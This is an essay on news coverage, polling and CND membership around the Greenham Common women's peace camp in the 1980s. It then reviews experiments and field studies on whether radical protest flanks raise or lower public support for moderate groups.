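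## News coverage and public image: Greenham Common and CND in the 1980s

Bertrand Russell founded the Committee of 100 partly because he thought reporters would cover arrests after they had tired of marches. He was right, but people who read about arrests form an opinion of the protesters as well as of the issue. A reader could learn from a report that American missiles were coming to Berkshire, oppose them, and still dislike the women camping outside the base.

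News coverage of the women at Greenham Common could bring CND recruits, or reduce its support if readers assumed that the women spoke for CND. Greenham Common is a good case for studying these effects because pollsters in the 1980s asked separately about the missiles, unilateralism and the women at the camp.

### From a march to a camp

In August 1981 Ann Pettitt and three other women organized a march from Cardiff to Greenham Common, about 110 miles away, where the United States planned to keep 96 cruise missiles. *Widening the web* (McDonald, 2017), a thesis that draws on CND's archives, describes how the organizers repeatedly asked CND's executive for help and eventually got £250 for advertising and leaflets. About fifty people set out, wanting a televised debate with the defence secretary, John Nott, but the press was losing interest. The day before the march was due to reach the base,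 four women from the march went ahead to chain themselves to its fence, a tactic they took from the suffragettes.

Some of the marchers stayed, and in February 1982 the women at the camp decided that only women could live there, though men could still visit during the day. Accounts of the reason differ. The camp's own chronology, the Danish Peace Academy's *Greenham factor*, presents the decision as a way of resisting eviction, since the local council had given the camp two weeks' notice on January 20. Pettitt, who was not present, later wrote that the remaining men had outstayed their welcome and avoided the housework.

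The camp soon combined large legal gatherings with small illegal ones. In March 1982 about 10,000 people came to the base for a spring festival, 300 women blockaded it for 24 hours, and police made 34 arrests. In May the authorities took nine hours to demolish the camp, and the women moved to a strip of government land nearer the road. Four of them spent a week in prison for refusing to promise a court that they would keep the peace.

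On December 12, 1982, at least 30,000 women surrounded the Greenham Common base. A camper's account in Chatham House's *Date with history* (2023) gives the number as more than 35,000 and describes how they covered the nine-mile fence with family photographs. On New Year's Day, a smaller group got inside and danced on a half-built missile silo.

The actions of the following autumn were harder to present as charming. According to *30 years ago* (Beale, 2013), 1,500 women joined an action on October 29, 1983 that cut down parts of the fence. The first missiles arrived in mid-November. Kate Hudson, a later general secretary of CND, recalls the new defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, telling parliament that protesters who got too close to the missiles could be shot. Women attacked the fence again at another mass demonstration in December, and by the end of the year they had camps at every gate.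 In April 1984 police tore down the shelters and made many arrests, but the women came back.

Many of the women ended up in court, and they also used the courts for publicity. In 1984 a group of them joined two American congressmen in suing President Reagan in New York, arguing that the missiles broke international law. The judge ruled that the question was for politicians to decide. The women had already planned a speaking tour of the United States around the case, whatever the result.

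### From "Mrs" to "harridans"

At first most newspapers treated the Greenham women as eccentric but harmless. After they encircled the base in December 1982, the *Daily Mail* called the protest "moving but misguided". Ruth Wallsgrove reviewed the coverage in *Greenham Inside and out*, published by the feminist magazine *Spare Rib* in 1984. She noted that right-wing papers had dwelt on how many respectable women were there, and counted an average of five uses of "Mrs" per story. The *Daily Express* assured its readers that these women far outnumbered the "loudmouthed feminists".

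In December 1983, after another mass demonstration, the *Express* wrote of "Greenham Common harpies" and *The Sun* of "hysterical bands of harridans". Wallsgrove's cuttings show that the hostility began much earlier than the mid-1980s, when McDonald says it was worst. A week after the dance on the silo, the *Express* and the *Mail* both reported the divorce of Helen John, one of the camp's best-known members, and quoted her husband as saying it was frightening to see a housewife become a fervent feminist. By August 1983 the *Express* was calling the camp a "slatternly, disease-prone tip".

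Reporters could use the same fact to praise or blame the women. The women said they were protesting for their children's sake, and the *Daily Mirror* admired their sacrifices. Other papers said they had abandoned their children and gone to live in the mud.

Alison Young's book *Femininity in Dissent* (1990) is the best-known study of this coverage. According to McDonald's summary, Young found that the tabloids contrasted the women with polite society, for example by associating them with dirt rather than cleanliness and disease rather than health. The historian Anna Feigenbaum, cited in Physics Today's *Voices from a feminist antinuclear encampment*, found that tabloids typically portrayed the women as man-hating lesbians in a filthy camp. These are close readings of articles, not counts, and Wallsgrove was writing for a magazine that supported the camp. Even so, they leave little doubt about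 the tone of the right-wing papers. But *The Guardian* and, with a few exceptions, the *Mirror* remained sympathetic, so what people learned about Greenham depended a good deal on which paper they read.

The camp had changed too. Protesters had begun cutting the fence, which looked more threatening than hanging photographs on it, and the women-only rule had become better known. The sociologist Sasha Roseneil studied 35 Greenham activists and found that 10 percent of those who joined in 1981 identified as lesbian, compared with 67 percent of those who joined in 1983. Those percentages are based on very few people, but some campers remembered the same shift. Newspapers that disliked the protest could now report things that many of their readers in the 1980s would find shocking.

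The women answered with their own newsletters, songs and magazines, which raised money and brought in visitors but mostly reached existing supporters. *Disrupting the media frame at Greenham Common* divides the camp's history into early years of intense coverage and later years of media silence. One late story, published in *The Sun* in 1986, presented Pettitt as a repentant founder who blamed "loony lefties" for letting the missiles in. She wrote to CND to express her disgust at it.

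### Polls on the missiles, the bomb and the women

The camp became famous, and a poll published in 1984 found that only 6 percent of the British public had not heard of it. Some of the most useful figures on what people thought of it come from confidential poll summaries that Conservative Party staff prepared while Margaret Thatcher was prime minister. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Public Opinion Background Note 146* (1983), the polling company MORI asked people in January 1983, five weeks after the encirclement, whether the Greenham protest had changed their view of the campaign against cruise missiles. Thirty-one percent said it had made them more favorable to the campaign, 14 percent said less favorable, and 53 percent said it had made no difference. Men and women gave nearly the same answers.

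The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Public Opinion Background Note 156/157* (1983) records an April 1983 MORI poll in which 58 percent of women and 51 percent of men had an unfavorable view of the protesters. In the same poll, 22 percent of women and 31 percent of men supported them.

Some of the difference between the two polls may have arisen because the newspapers had three more months to influence their readers. But the breakdown by sex suggests that people also judged the protesters and the missiles separately. Women were more hostile than men to the protesters but also more opposed to the missiles. In a Marplan poll that January, 67 percent of women and 55 percent of men disapproved of the government's decision to accept cruise missiles. If dislike of the protesters had carried over to their cause, women in these polls should have supported the missiles more than men did.

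The January result needs some caution, because people are poor judges of what has changed their minds. Among Labour supporters, 45 percent said that Greenham had made them more favorable and 7 percent said less, but many of them probably opposed cruise missiles already and were showing their approval. Conservatives are a harder test because they were the least likely to sympathize. They split evenly, with 20 percent on each side, so the protest seems to have repelled no more of them than it attracted.

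A better test is whether opposition to the missiles rose. The table lists polls from the Conservative summaries, MORI results recorded in Ipsos' *Cruise missiles*, and two reports in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*.

| Date | Pollster | Against cruise | For cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | MORI (asked about "American nuclear weapons") | 59% | 31% |
| January 10–12, 1983 | Marplan | 61% | 27% |
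| January 18, 1983 | MORI | 54% | 36% |
| May 1983 | MORI | 42% | 44% |
| June 1983 | NOP | 38% | 48% |
| September 1983 | MORI | 44% | 45% |
| October 28, 1983 | MORI | 51% | 43% |
| October 31–November 1, 1983 | MORI | 50% | 38% |
| November 1983 | NOP | 47% | 37% |
| April 1984 | Gallup, for CND | 53% | Not reported |

MORI changed its wording several times, but it asked the same question in January 1983 and on October 28, and found opposition at 54 percent and then 51 percent. The Easter demonstrations and months of newspaper stories came between the two polls, but the camp's fame had not visibly increased opposition. *Spare Rib* came to a similar conclusion from the polls in *The Guardian*. It suggested that the encirclement might have had a temporary effect, but found that the balance of opinion in 1984 was essentially the same as in April 1981, before the camp existed.

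Opposition to cruise missiles fell sharply in the spring of 1983 and recovered in the autumn. The June general election is the most likely reason for the fall. In January more than a third of Conservative supporters had opposed the missiles. During the campaign the Conservatives defended them and Labour promised to refuse them, which gave those voters a reason to adopt their party's position. The Greenham Common camp was there throughout, so its presence alone cannot explain both the fall and the recovery.

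On October 25, 1983, just before the autumn polls, American troops invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, over British objections. *Poll shows British distrust of Reagan*, in The Press, describes an NOP survey in which 68 percent of people believed that the United States would fire cruise missiles from Britain against the British government's wishes. Women opposed the missiles by 52 percent to 29, while men narrowly favored them. MORI's poll of October 28, in which 51 percent were against, came a day before the women cut the fence. The fence-cutting is therefore hard to credit with the recovery. The missiles were also about to arrive and would have been in the news anyway.

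A Gallup poll for CND in April 1984 found 53 percent opposed to cruise missiles, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to *Cruise opposition up* (The Press, 1984). CND welcomed the increase, but a three-point change between two ordinary polls could be chance. By October 1985, another Gallup poll, for a consultancy that opposed CND, had found most people in favor of keeping the missiles (Laurence and Cowton, 1985). Whether to remove missiles that have already arrived is a different question from whether to accept them, and CND and its opponents argued at length over the wording of each other's polls.

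Support for unilateralism hardly moved in the camp's first years. Rai lists it at 21 percent in September 1980 and 23 percent in October 1981, and MORI found 23 percent again in January 1983 when it repeated its 1981 question. This was about the level of the early 1960s. Support for keeping an independent British deterrent rose from 52 to 59 percent between MORI's two polls. Britain's victory in the 1982 Falklands war, which came between them, is a more plausible cause of that rise than the camp.

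Later polls appear to show a large increase in support, which Gallup put at 33 percent in August 1986 and 44 percent in September. A jump of 11 points in a month is a reason to check the questions, which asked about giving up "relying on nuclear weapons for defence", a milder idea than getting rid of them. *Spirit and numbers in CND*, a letter by Lewis, one of CND's most persistent critics, reports that in the same period 66 percent told Gallup that Britain should keep nuclear weapons as long as the Soviet Union had them.

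Attention to an issue does not always help the people who raise it. Gallup regularly asked people which topics on a list politicians should concentrate on at the next election. The share choosing defence rose from 30 percent in December 1982 to 37 percent in January 1983, the largest increase on the list. The Falklands were in the news again that month, so Greenham can explain only part of the increase. But the Conservatives' lead over Labour as the best party on defence also grew slightly, to 32 points. When MORI asked Conservative supporters in March why they backed the party, Thatcher's strength of character came first and the handling of the Falklands second. Defence and disarmament came well down the list, so people who opposed cruise missiles could easily vote for the party that was bringing them in.

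### CND's membership

CND grew from 4,287 members in 1979 to about 50,000 by 1982. Bruce Kent, the Catholic priest who became its general secretary in 1980, told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that four or five events had combined to restart its growth that year, including NATO's decision to deploy cruise missiles and the plan to buy Trident, a new submarine missile. The Greenham camp did not yet exist in 1980, and hardly anyone had heard of it for most of 1981, when about 15,000 people joined CND.

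The camp may have had more to do with the next stage of growth. CND announced 84,000 members at its 1983 conference and peaked in 1984 at 100,000 or 110,000, depending on the count. Those were the years when the camp was most famous and the tabloids were most abusive. Membership roughly doubled, which would be odd if the women's bad reputation had been putting large numbers of people off CND.

The missiles are again a rival explanation for CND's growth. *Britain's CND holds conference* (Penner, 1984) reports that Kent told delegates in December 1983 of a rush of recruits in the few weeks after the first missiles landed. The arrival of cruise seems to have frightened these people into joining, though it might have been expected to make those who had joined to prevent it give up. Nobody asked the new members whether the camp had influenced them, so its share of the increase is unknown.

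CND membership declined after the peak. For 1985, one source gives 92,000 members, while another reports that CND claimed a stable 110,000. By 1986 membership was back to 84,000. The missiles had been in place for more than two years, and the press had lost much of its interest in Greenham. The timing fits fatigue better than a reaction against the women, whose worst publicity came while membership was growing.

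### What CND's leaders said in public and in private

CND's leaders were polite about the camp from the start. Joan Ruddock, its chair, visited in November 1981, and Kent praised the "now famous" camp at that year's conference. Greenham women spoke at a CND rally in Hyde Park in June 1982. CND planned its main Easter 1983 demonstration around the base, and about 70,000 people formed a 14-mile chain from Greenham past Aldermaston to a weapons factory at Burghfield. CND's archive holds the pamphlet *Welcome to the Greenham Common Blockade* (Wilson Center, 1983), which invited people to join an illegal blockade of the base at the same time and gave them legal advice.

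CND received many angry letters about the demonstration, some criticizing it for condoning the women's actions and others accusing it of sabotaging their initiative. Ruddock tried to satisfy both sides in a magazine interview that July. She described the women as sincere, brave and a "small, though significant, part of the campaign", but also placed them among the movement's "more extreme wings". She complained that the press sensationalized the women and ignored the thousands of men and women who worked for disarmament in more orthodox ways. The Grosvenor Square sit-down of 1961 had prompted the same complaint.

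Relations were worse in private. On October 25, 1983, Kent went to Greenham to propose a torchlit vigil that December for both men and women, and the women turned it down. A CND committee's minutes from November recorded "painful disputes" over whether every action at the base had to be women-only, and an "impasse". One camper, Jane Freer, disliked CND's editing of a Greenham newsletter so much that she burned 5,000 copies.

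CND's members were also divided. In the spring of 1983 its magazine, *Sanity*, ran a debate about women and the peace movement, which opened with an article critical of the women's movement at Greenham. *Sanity* reported that nine out of ten letters agreed with the article. McDonald points out that the magazine printed no contribution from the camp. A year later a member wrote to *Sanity* that the Greenham women had become "our biggest liability" with the general public.

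These arguments differed from the one that had divided CND in 1960, when Collins and Russell fell out over whether to break the law. In 1983 the main complaint was that the camp excluded men, and members who objected to this could still be willing to blockade a gate.

### Why CND did not split again

The first reason is that the Greenham women's camp was never part of CND, whereas CND's own president had founded the Committee of 100. The women had their own funds and supporters, and did not want CND to lead them. When newspapers attacked them, Ruddock could defend their courage without having to defend everything they did. In December 1983 CND's conference ended the immediate dispute by voting to support the women's independent actions.

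CND also organized marches, letter-writing and lobbying, and in 1983 it asked its members to canvass their neighbors about nuclear weapons. People who disliked the camp could therefore work for CND without going near it. In 1984 CND set up Cruisewatch, a network of volunteers, open to men, who followed the missile convoys whenever they left Greenham on exercise. The volunteers tracked every convoy for six years, although Heseltine had said that the convoys would melt into the countryside. They depended on the Greenham women for news of the convoys, and some of the women resented CND for taking the credit.

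Labour had also adopted unilateral disarmament by the early 1980s under Michael Foot, an early CND leader, and it kept a non-nuclear policy for most of the decade. Unlike Collins in 1960, CND's leaders therefore did not risk losing a crucial party vote by tolerating a peace camp.

CND dropped its objection to breaking the law. In 1985 Kent, as general secretary, tried to cut through the fence at Molesworth in Cambridgeshire, the second base due to receive cruise missiles, while police looked on. CND had chosen Molesworth as its main target partly because the small Christian camp there admitted both sexes. Hansard's *RAF Molesworth* records 106 arrests for criminal damage at the base by mid-April. The government then made trespass there a crime and banned protesters from sticking even ribbons to the fence. The Press' *Arrests at U.K. air base* (1985) reported CND's announcement that more than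 100 people had broken all 17 of the new by-laws.

The Snowball campaign, which Angie Zelter started in Norfolk, spread fence cutting to people who would never have lived in a camp. Supporters cut the wire openly, accepted arrest and tried to bring more people each time. At the Capenhurst nuclear plant in Cheshire, arrests rose from 14 in January to 29 in April and 31 in July, according to a participants' account held by The Sparrows' Nest, an archive in Nottingham. After the July action, about fifty demonstrators began a six-mile sponsored walk to the police station. According to the catalog entry for the East Anglian Film Archive's *Snowball Campaigners Stage A Sit In On The Road* (1987), 2,000 people cut fences at 37 bases over two years, and police made about 2,500 arrests over three. Sixty people had served prison sentences, including Kent, whom CND chose as its chair in 1987.

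These figures are in the same range as the Committee of 100's, but Snowball caused no comparable quarrel. civilresistance.info's literature guide, *Opposition to Nuclear Weapons up to 1990*, describes direct action as more widespread in the 1980s than in the first wave and less controversial within the movement. Not everyone agreed on how far it should go. In *British movement escalates tactics*, Wilson (1984), who had visited peace camps that summer, found more groups supporting direct action, but also reported that police had raided the Alconbury camp and charged eight people with conspiracy after someone damaged the runway lights.

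Unity had drawbacks for CND. Anderson, writing in 1988, thought that CND had remained an umbrella for "the wire-cutters as well as the lobbyists" by sometimes adopting bland positions that nobody could object to. Unity also tied CND to camps it did not control. Women at Molesworth made several allegations of rape in 1985 and 1986, one of which reached the police, who brought no charges. CND replied that peace camps were autonomous. In March 1987, 22 women from Molesworth and Greenham occupied the offices of *Sanity* until its editors agreed to publish an account of the allegations and of CND's failings. The lasting split of the decade was within the Greenham camp, where a dispute over racism in 1987 set one gate against the others and drove many women away.

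### Did the camp narrow the movement's appeal?

Critics in CND argued that the camp had made opposition to cruise missiles look like a cause for feminists and eccentrics. The April 1983 poll supported their view, as did market research that CND commissioned in 1984, in which people unsympathetic to CND showed "a very strong prejudice against the Greenham women". McDonald concludes from that year's evidence that few members of the public distinguished between the camp and CND. A 51-year-old CND member whom *Spare Rib* interviewed in a London street admired the women's courage but thought that their extreme feminist image put people off and might do more harm than good.

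Meg Beresford, who succeeded Kent as general secretary in 1985, disagreed. In a planning paper of July 1984, she told CND's executive that research showed the camp had done more than any other activity to awaken public concern about cruise missiles. She may have been right about awareness, since nearly everyone had heard of Greenham. But the polls show no lasting rise in opposition after the encirclement, so the women probably awakened concern among people who already disliked the missiles.

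The market research is also weaker evidence for the critics than it seems. It found prejudice among people who were already against CND, whereas sympathizers blamed the newspapers for distorting what the women were like. CND would have lost support only if some of its opponents had been open to persuasion and the camp had put them off. In 1986 CND tried to win such people over with a professionally planned advertising campaign aimed particularly at women. The advertisements showed no mud or arrests, but the consultants who assessed the results found that the campaign had encouraged sympathizers and made little impression on the unsympathetic, so it had done no better with them than the camp had.

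*Spare Rib*'s street survey suggests why the camp's unpopularity might have done CND so little damage. Interviewers spoke to 41 women, too few to represent the country, in a market near the magazine's office. About a third said Greenham had made them more favorable to disarmament or more attentive to it. When asked which kind of protest they would rather join, half chose something like CND, and only one in ten chose a women-only protest like Greenham.

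## How the public judges moderates when radicals are present

Most of the women *Spare Rib* interviewed in 1984 preferred other kinds of protest to Greenham's, but nobody knows whether they would have liked CND more or less if the camp had never existed. Opinion polls cannot settle this, because they only recorded opinion in a Britain that had militants. Social scientists have tried to address the problem with experiments that randomly assign some people to read about a radical group before judging a moderate one. The groups are usually invented, and the causes are mostly climate change and animal rights, so the results may not hold for nuclear weapons.

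### From the news report to the verdict

Suppose someone reads about activists blocking a road, and then about a group in the same movement that lobbies and holds legal marches. If a contrast effect occurs, the reader compares the second group with the road-blockers, and its marches look tamer than they would have on their own. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so a group that looks more reasonable also seems more like them. Psychologists call this feeling of similarity or closeness to a group "identification", and large reviews of the research have found that it is one of the main reasons people support protest groups. A reader who identifies more with the lawful group becomes more willing to sign its petition or give it money.

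Guilt by association occurs when people put moderates and radicals in one category, such as "climate protesters" or "ban-the-bombers". The moderates then look more extreme than their own conduct would suggest, and people identify with and support them less. How radicals affect support for moderates depends on whether people compare the two groups or treat them as one.

Simpson and colleagues also considered whether people's support for moderates depends on what they think others believe. A reader may assume that most people disapprove of the road-blockers and therefore approve of the lobbyists, and so feel more comfortable supporting the lobbyists too.

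### Two experiments with 2,772 people

Simpson and colleagues recruited Americans through an online work platform, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents in the first experiment. Everyone read about two groups from the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demands separately, creating four versions, and kept the second group's description the same.

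The first experiment concerned animal rights and had 1,116 participants. They first read about an activist group whose agenda and tactics were each either moderate or radical. With the moderate agenda, the group wanted better conditions on factory farms, and with the radical one, it wanted people to stop using animals for food. The moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins. The radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails, and some members advocated violence against farmers. Participants then read about a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held lawful demonstrations to raise awareness, and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. Support averaged 5.01 among those who had read about moderate tactics and 5.25 among those who had read about radical ones.

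The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used invented climate groups and 100-point scales. One group lawfully lobbied and educated the public. The other used either moderate or radical tactics. In the radical version, it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the lawful group was 69.3 when the other group used moderate tactics and 73.2 when it used radical ones. Willingness to sign the lawful group's petition or attend one of its events rose from 48.9 to 53.1.

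These gains in support are small. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was about 1.7 points in the first experiment and 27.8 in the second, so both gains equal 0.14 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each half of either experiment, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the reading had no effect.

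Participants' other answers fit the contrast explanation. After reading about radical tactics, people rated the lawful group's tactics as less radical and identified with the group more. Identification rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in both experiments, slightly more than support did. But the experiments measured identification and did not vary it, so some participants may have felt close to the group because they already supported it.

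The first group's demands made little difference to how people judged the second, lawful group. In the climate experiment, they had no detectable effect on any answer about the lawful group. In the animal rights experiment, radical demands made participants identify somewhat more with the lawful group but not support it more. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust what groups do more than their mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

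Radical tactics raised average support for the lawful animal rights group from 4.90 to 5.32 when the radicals' demands were moderate, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when their demands were also radical. The climate experiment shows the same pattern more weakly, with gains of 5.1 and 2.6 points. In both experiments, the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, moderates gain most from a flank that has similar goals but uses more aggressive tactics, which was roughly the Committee of 100's relationship to CND.

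In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the lawful group's gain. Radical demands had a larger effect, reducing support for the group from 4.46 to 2.53. Support for the broader cause, such as willingness to eat less meat or approval of climate policies, did not change in either experiment.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their procedure may favor contrast because participants read about the second group only minutes after the first. A newspaper reader who sees reports of a sit-down in September and a march at Easter might remember only that anti-nuclear protesters cause trouble. In one analysis, the researchers also found some guilt by association. When they controlled for beliefs about what other people thought, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the lawful climate group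 was negative.

Every participant in the experiments read about two groups, a moderate one and either a radical one or a second moderate one. The experiments therefore do not show how the moderate group would have fared alone.

### Losses for the cause

Two of the same researchers had earlier been more pessimistic about militancy. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) argued that actions that win publicity tend to lose popular support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which seems to be an earlier version of the work, describes three experiments on protests for animal rights, for Black Lives Matter and against Donald Trump. Extreme tactics, defined in the paper to include blocking traffic, reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement.

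This result is compatible with a gain for moderates. Readers who learn about a lawful group as well as the radicals can shift their support to it, an option that readers who learn only about the radicals don't have. It is harder to reconcile the findings on support for the cause itself, which fell in these experiments but not in those of Simpson and colleagues.

Later studies of climate protest have not settled the question. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain. They found that readers turned against activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but found no evidence of harm to the wider movement. Joly tested mass obstruction, the closest modern equivalent of a sit-down, and found that the public disliked it without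 significantly changing its view of the activists' goals. Adding vigilantes to the scenario who intervened against the protesters, much as workmen had attacked the Direct Action Committee at North Pickenham in 1958, did not alter people's reactions.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the largest of these experiments, did find harm to the movement in a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and were compared with a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

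The French researchers also looked for a gain for a more moderate group and found none. If they divided the sample evenly, about 1,600 people read each version, enough to detect a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues reported. This is the most serious evidence against a general contrast effect, especially since an occupation and a blockade resemble anti-nuclear direct action more than throwing stones at cars does.

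### A British gain and an American doubt

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, tested the idea independently in two countries. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups, which were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. To see whether a peaceful group gained support when the other group was violent, the researchers compared participants who had read the same description of the peaceful group but different descriptions of the other. They measured support as willingness to join the group's protests, donate to it or share its posts.

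The British experiment had 485 participants. In its scenario, students were protesting a university's plan to serve less environmentally friendly food at its events. The moderate group, PlanetVeg, held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. A second group, SuperGreens, was either peaceful or violent. In the violent version, it harassed people who ignored its petition, and its demonstration left a security guard injured. Average support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the American gains two years earlier. Identification with PlanetVeg rose by 0.31 standard deviations.

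Readers thought PlanetVeg slightly more extreme when SuperGreens was violent (2.32 against 2.08), although the usual contrast effect should have made it seem less extreme. They may have supported PlanetVeg to side against people who had hurt a guard, even though their bad impression of SuperGreens had slightly affected their view of PlanetVeg. They were also an unusually friendly audience, since only 6.8 percent scored at or below the midpoint on a scale of environmental sympathy.

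In the American experiment, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking in Utah. The radicals' demonstration turned into a riot, and they vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the peaceful group was 3.83 when it appeared alongside these radicals and 3.56 when it appeared alongside another peaceful group. The difference of 0.16 standard deviations could easily be due to chance, but it is almost the same as the effect Simpson and colleagues found, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. Support rose by about half a point among participants who sympathized with environmental causes and did not rise among the least sympathetic, but the difference between these two audiences was also statistically uncertain.

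Support for the American radicals was lower when they appeared beside peaceful activists (1.91) than beside other violent ones (2.70). In Britain the corresponding drop was too small to be sure of. Dasch and colleagues suggest that the articles may explain part of the difference between the countries. In the American article, the two groups had once been a single organization and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past.

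*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans. Support for PlanetVeg differed by only 0.03 standard deviations depending on whether SuperGreens was peaceful or violent. Kane chose the sample size to detect the original gain of 0.50, so the result casts doubt on a gain that large, at least among Americans. The sample was too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.14, which would take about 1,600 people for an 80 percent chance of detection.

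### A week on the M25

Social Change Lab, a research organization that studies protest, studied the question outside the laboratory in November 2022, when the British climate group Just Stop Oil planned to spend a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov question 1,741 people on the Friday before the protests and again the week after. Of these, 1,415 replied both times. The moderate organization was Friends of the Earth, an environmental charity that most of them would have known for years.

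The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. More importantly for a flank effect, the more people's awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown, the more favorable they tended to become toward Friends of the Earth. Growing awareness was not linked to growing support for climate policies, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative.

The effect is very small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with a 0.09-point increase in support for Friends of the Earth, which implies a rise in support of about 0.02 points. Support actually rose by 0.06 points, so the protests would account for only about a third of the increase even if the whole link were causal. Social Change Lab equated the 2.6-point rise in the share of supporters with 1.75 million people, but the protests can explain only part of that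 rise.

A United Nations climate summit, COP27, took place during the same two weeks. People who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the summit and Just Stop Oil, and the summit might have made them warm to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should then also have produced a link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies, but the group found no such link. This reply is reasonable, though people can come to like a well-known charity without changing their minds about policy. Respondents also answered questions about both organizations together, which may have prompted the comparison the survey was meant to measure.

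Despite these weaknesses, the survey covered a situation that most experiments avoid, in which the protesters were real and widely disliked and people heard about them through ordinary newspaper and television coverage. Support for the lawful organization showed no sign of collapsing.

### How long the effect lasts, and for whom

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) followed a real movement for longer in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*. They collected 2,376 articles from eight German news outlets and 225,121 reader comments. They then used a language model, checked against human coders, to judge how favorable each article and comment was to Fridays for Future, which mainly held authorized demonstrations. Its radical counterpart, Last Generation, was known for unannounced traffic blockades and vandalism.

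Opinion of Fridays for Future was changing anyway, so the researchers compared what followed news about Last Generation with what followed news about Fridays for Future itself, and counted only the difference as a flank effect. Articles' treatment of the moderates held steady after a month with a lot of radical protest in the news, but got worse after coverage of the moderates' own protests. This difference counted as a positive flank effect, even though the moderates' treatment had not improved. The decline after their own protests suggests that journalists were tiring of them. Bertrand Russell complained in 1961 that the press was tiring of CND in the same way.

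Readers' reactions depended on their politics. In comments at left-leaning outlets, every ten recent articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a more favorable view of Fridays for Future by 7 percent. At right-leaning outlets, the same amount of coverage lowered the odds by 5 percent. Last Generation seems to have made Fridays for Future look better to some readers by contrast and worse to others by association. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, party loyalty made no difference to the flank effect, but the participants all read the same plain description, whereas the German readers had chosen their newspapers.

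The gains did not last. Over the longer term, comments at left-leaning outlets grew friendlier to Fridays for Future as protest coverage accumulated, but every hundred articles about Last Generation improved their tone only half as much as a hundred about Fridays for Future. People who comment on news sites are a small, unusually committed part of the public, so these figures reflect partisans' reactions and may exaggerate how divided everyone else was.

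Other research on real events has found guilt by association. Dasch and colleagues cite one study in which an unexpected riot reduced support for Barcelona's anti-austerity movement, and another in which the Green Party received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby, even though the party had not committed it.

The table brings together the experiments that measured what happened to a separate moderate group.

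| Experiment | Participants | What the radicals did | Effect on the moderate group's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 Americans | Blocked traffic, threw entrails, in some cases advocated violence | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 Americans | Damaged property, threw stones at cars | Up 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 485 | Harassed people, injured a guard | Up 0.50 |
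| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 455 | Rioted, vandalized a house, destroyed property | Up 0.16, possibly chance |
| Kane | 127 Americans | Same as in the British experiment | Up 0.03, possibly chance |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 French | Occupied an office, blocked transport or damaged infrastructure | No gain found |

None of the six studies found a net loss for the moderates. The results range from no gain to a moderate gain, and the larger experiments found less of a gain than the British one did.

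### Keeping a distance

An Austrian experiment may explain some of this variation. *They're going too far* tested 1,407 adults, representative of the country in age, gender and region, and varied how a moderate climate group responded to radicals. The radicals' presence increased support for the moderates only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. Distancing made the moderates look less radical, and people then identified with them more.

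*Study of the month*, on the University of Hamburg's Climate Matters blog, gives seemingly opposite advice, recommending that radical and moderate groups emphasize what they have in common. Moderates can follow both pieces of advice by repeating the radicals' grievances while rejecting their methods. Collins tried to do this with the Committee of 100, but their bad-tempered dispute drew attention to itself as well as to nuclear weapons.

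However, Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, or even turn into a loss, if opponents convince the public that moderates and radicals are one group. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) describe one such attempt in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. In 2023 the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour and Just Stop Oil both wanted to stop new licenses for North Sea oil and gas. Between May and July, polls moved from a narrow preference for such a ban to a preference against it, mostly because Conservative voters turned against it.

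Berglund and colleagues doubt that Just Stop Oil caused the change. In a small survey that July, only 17 of 250 people could say with reasonable accuracy what the group wanted. The government was also arguing that Britain needed its own oil and gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By February 2025 opinion had moved back. Linking Labour with unpopular protesters may have helped the government for a few months, but the polls cannot separate that effect from the effect of the government's argument about energy.

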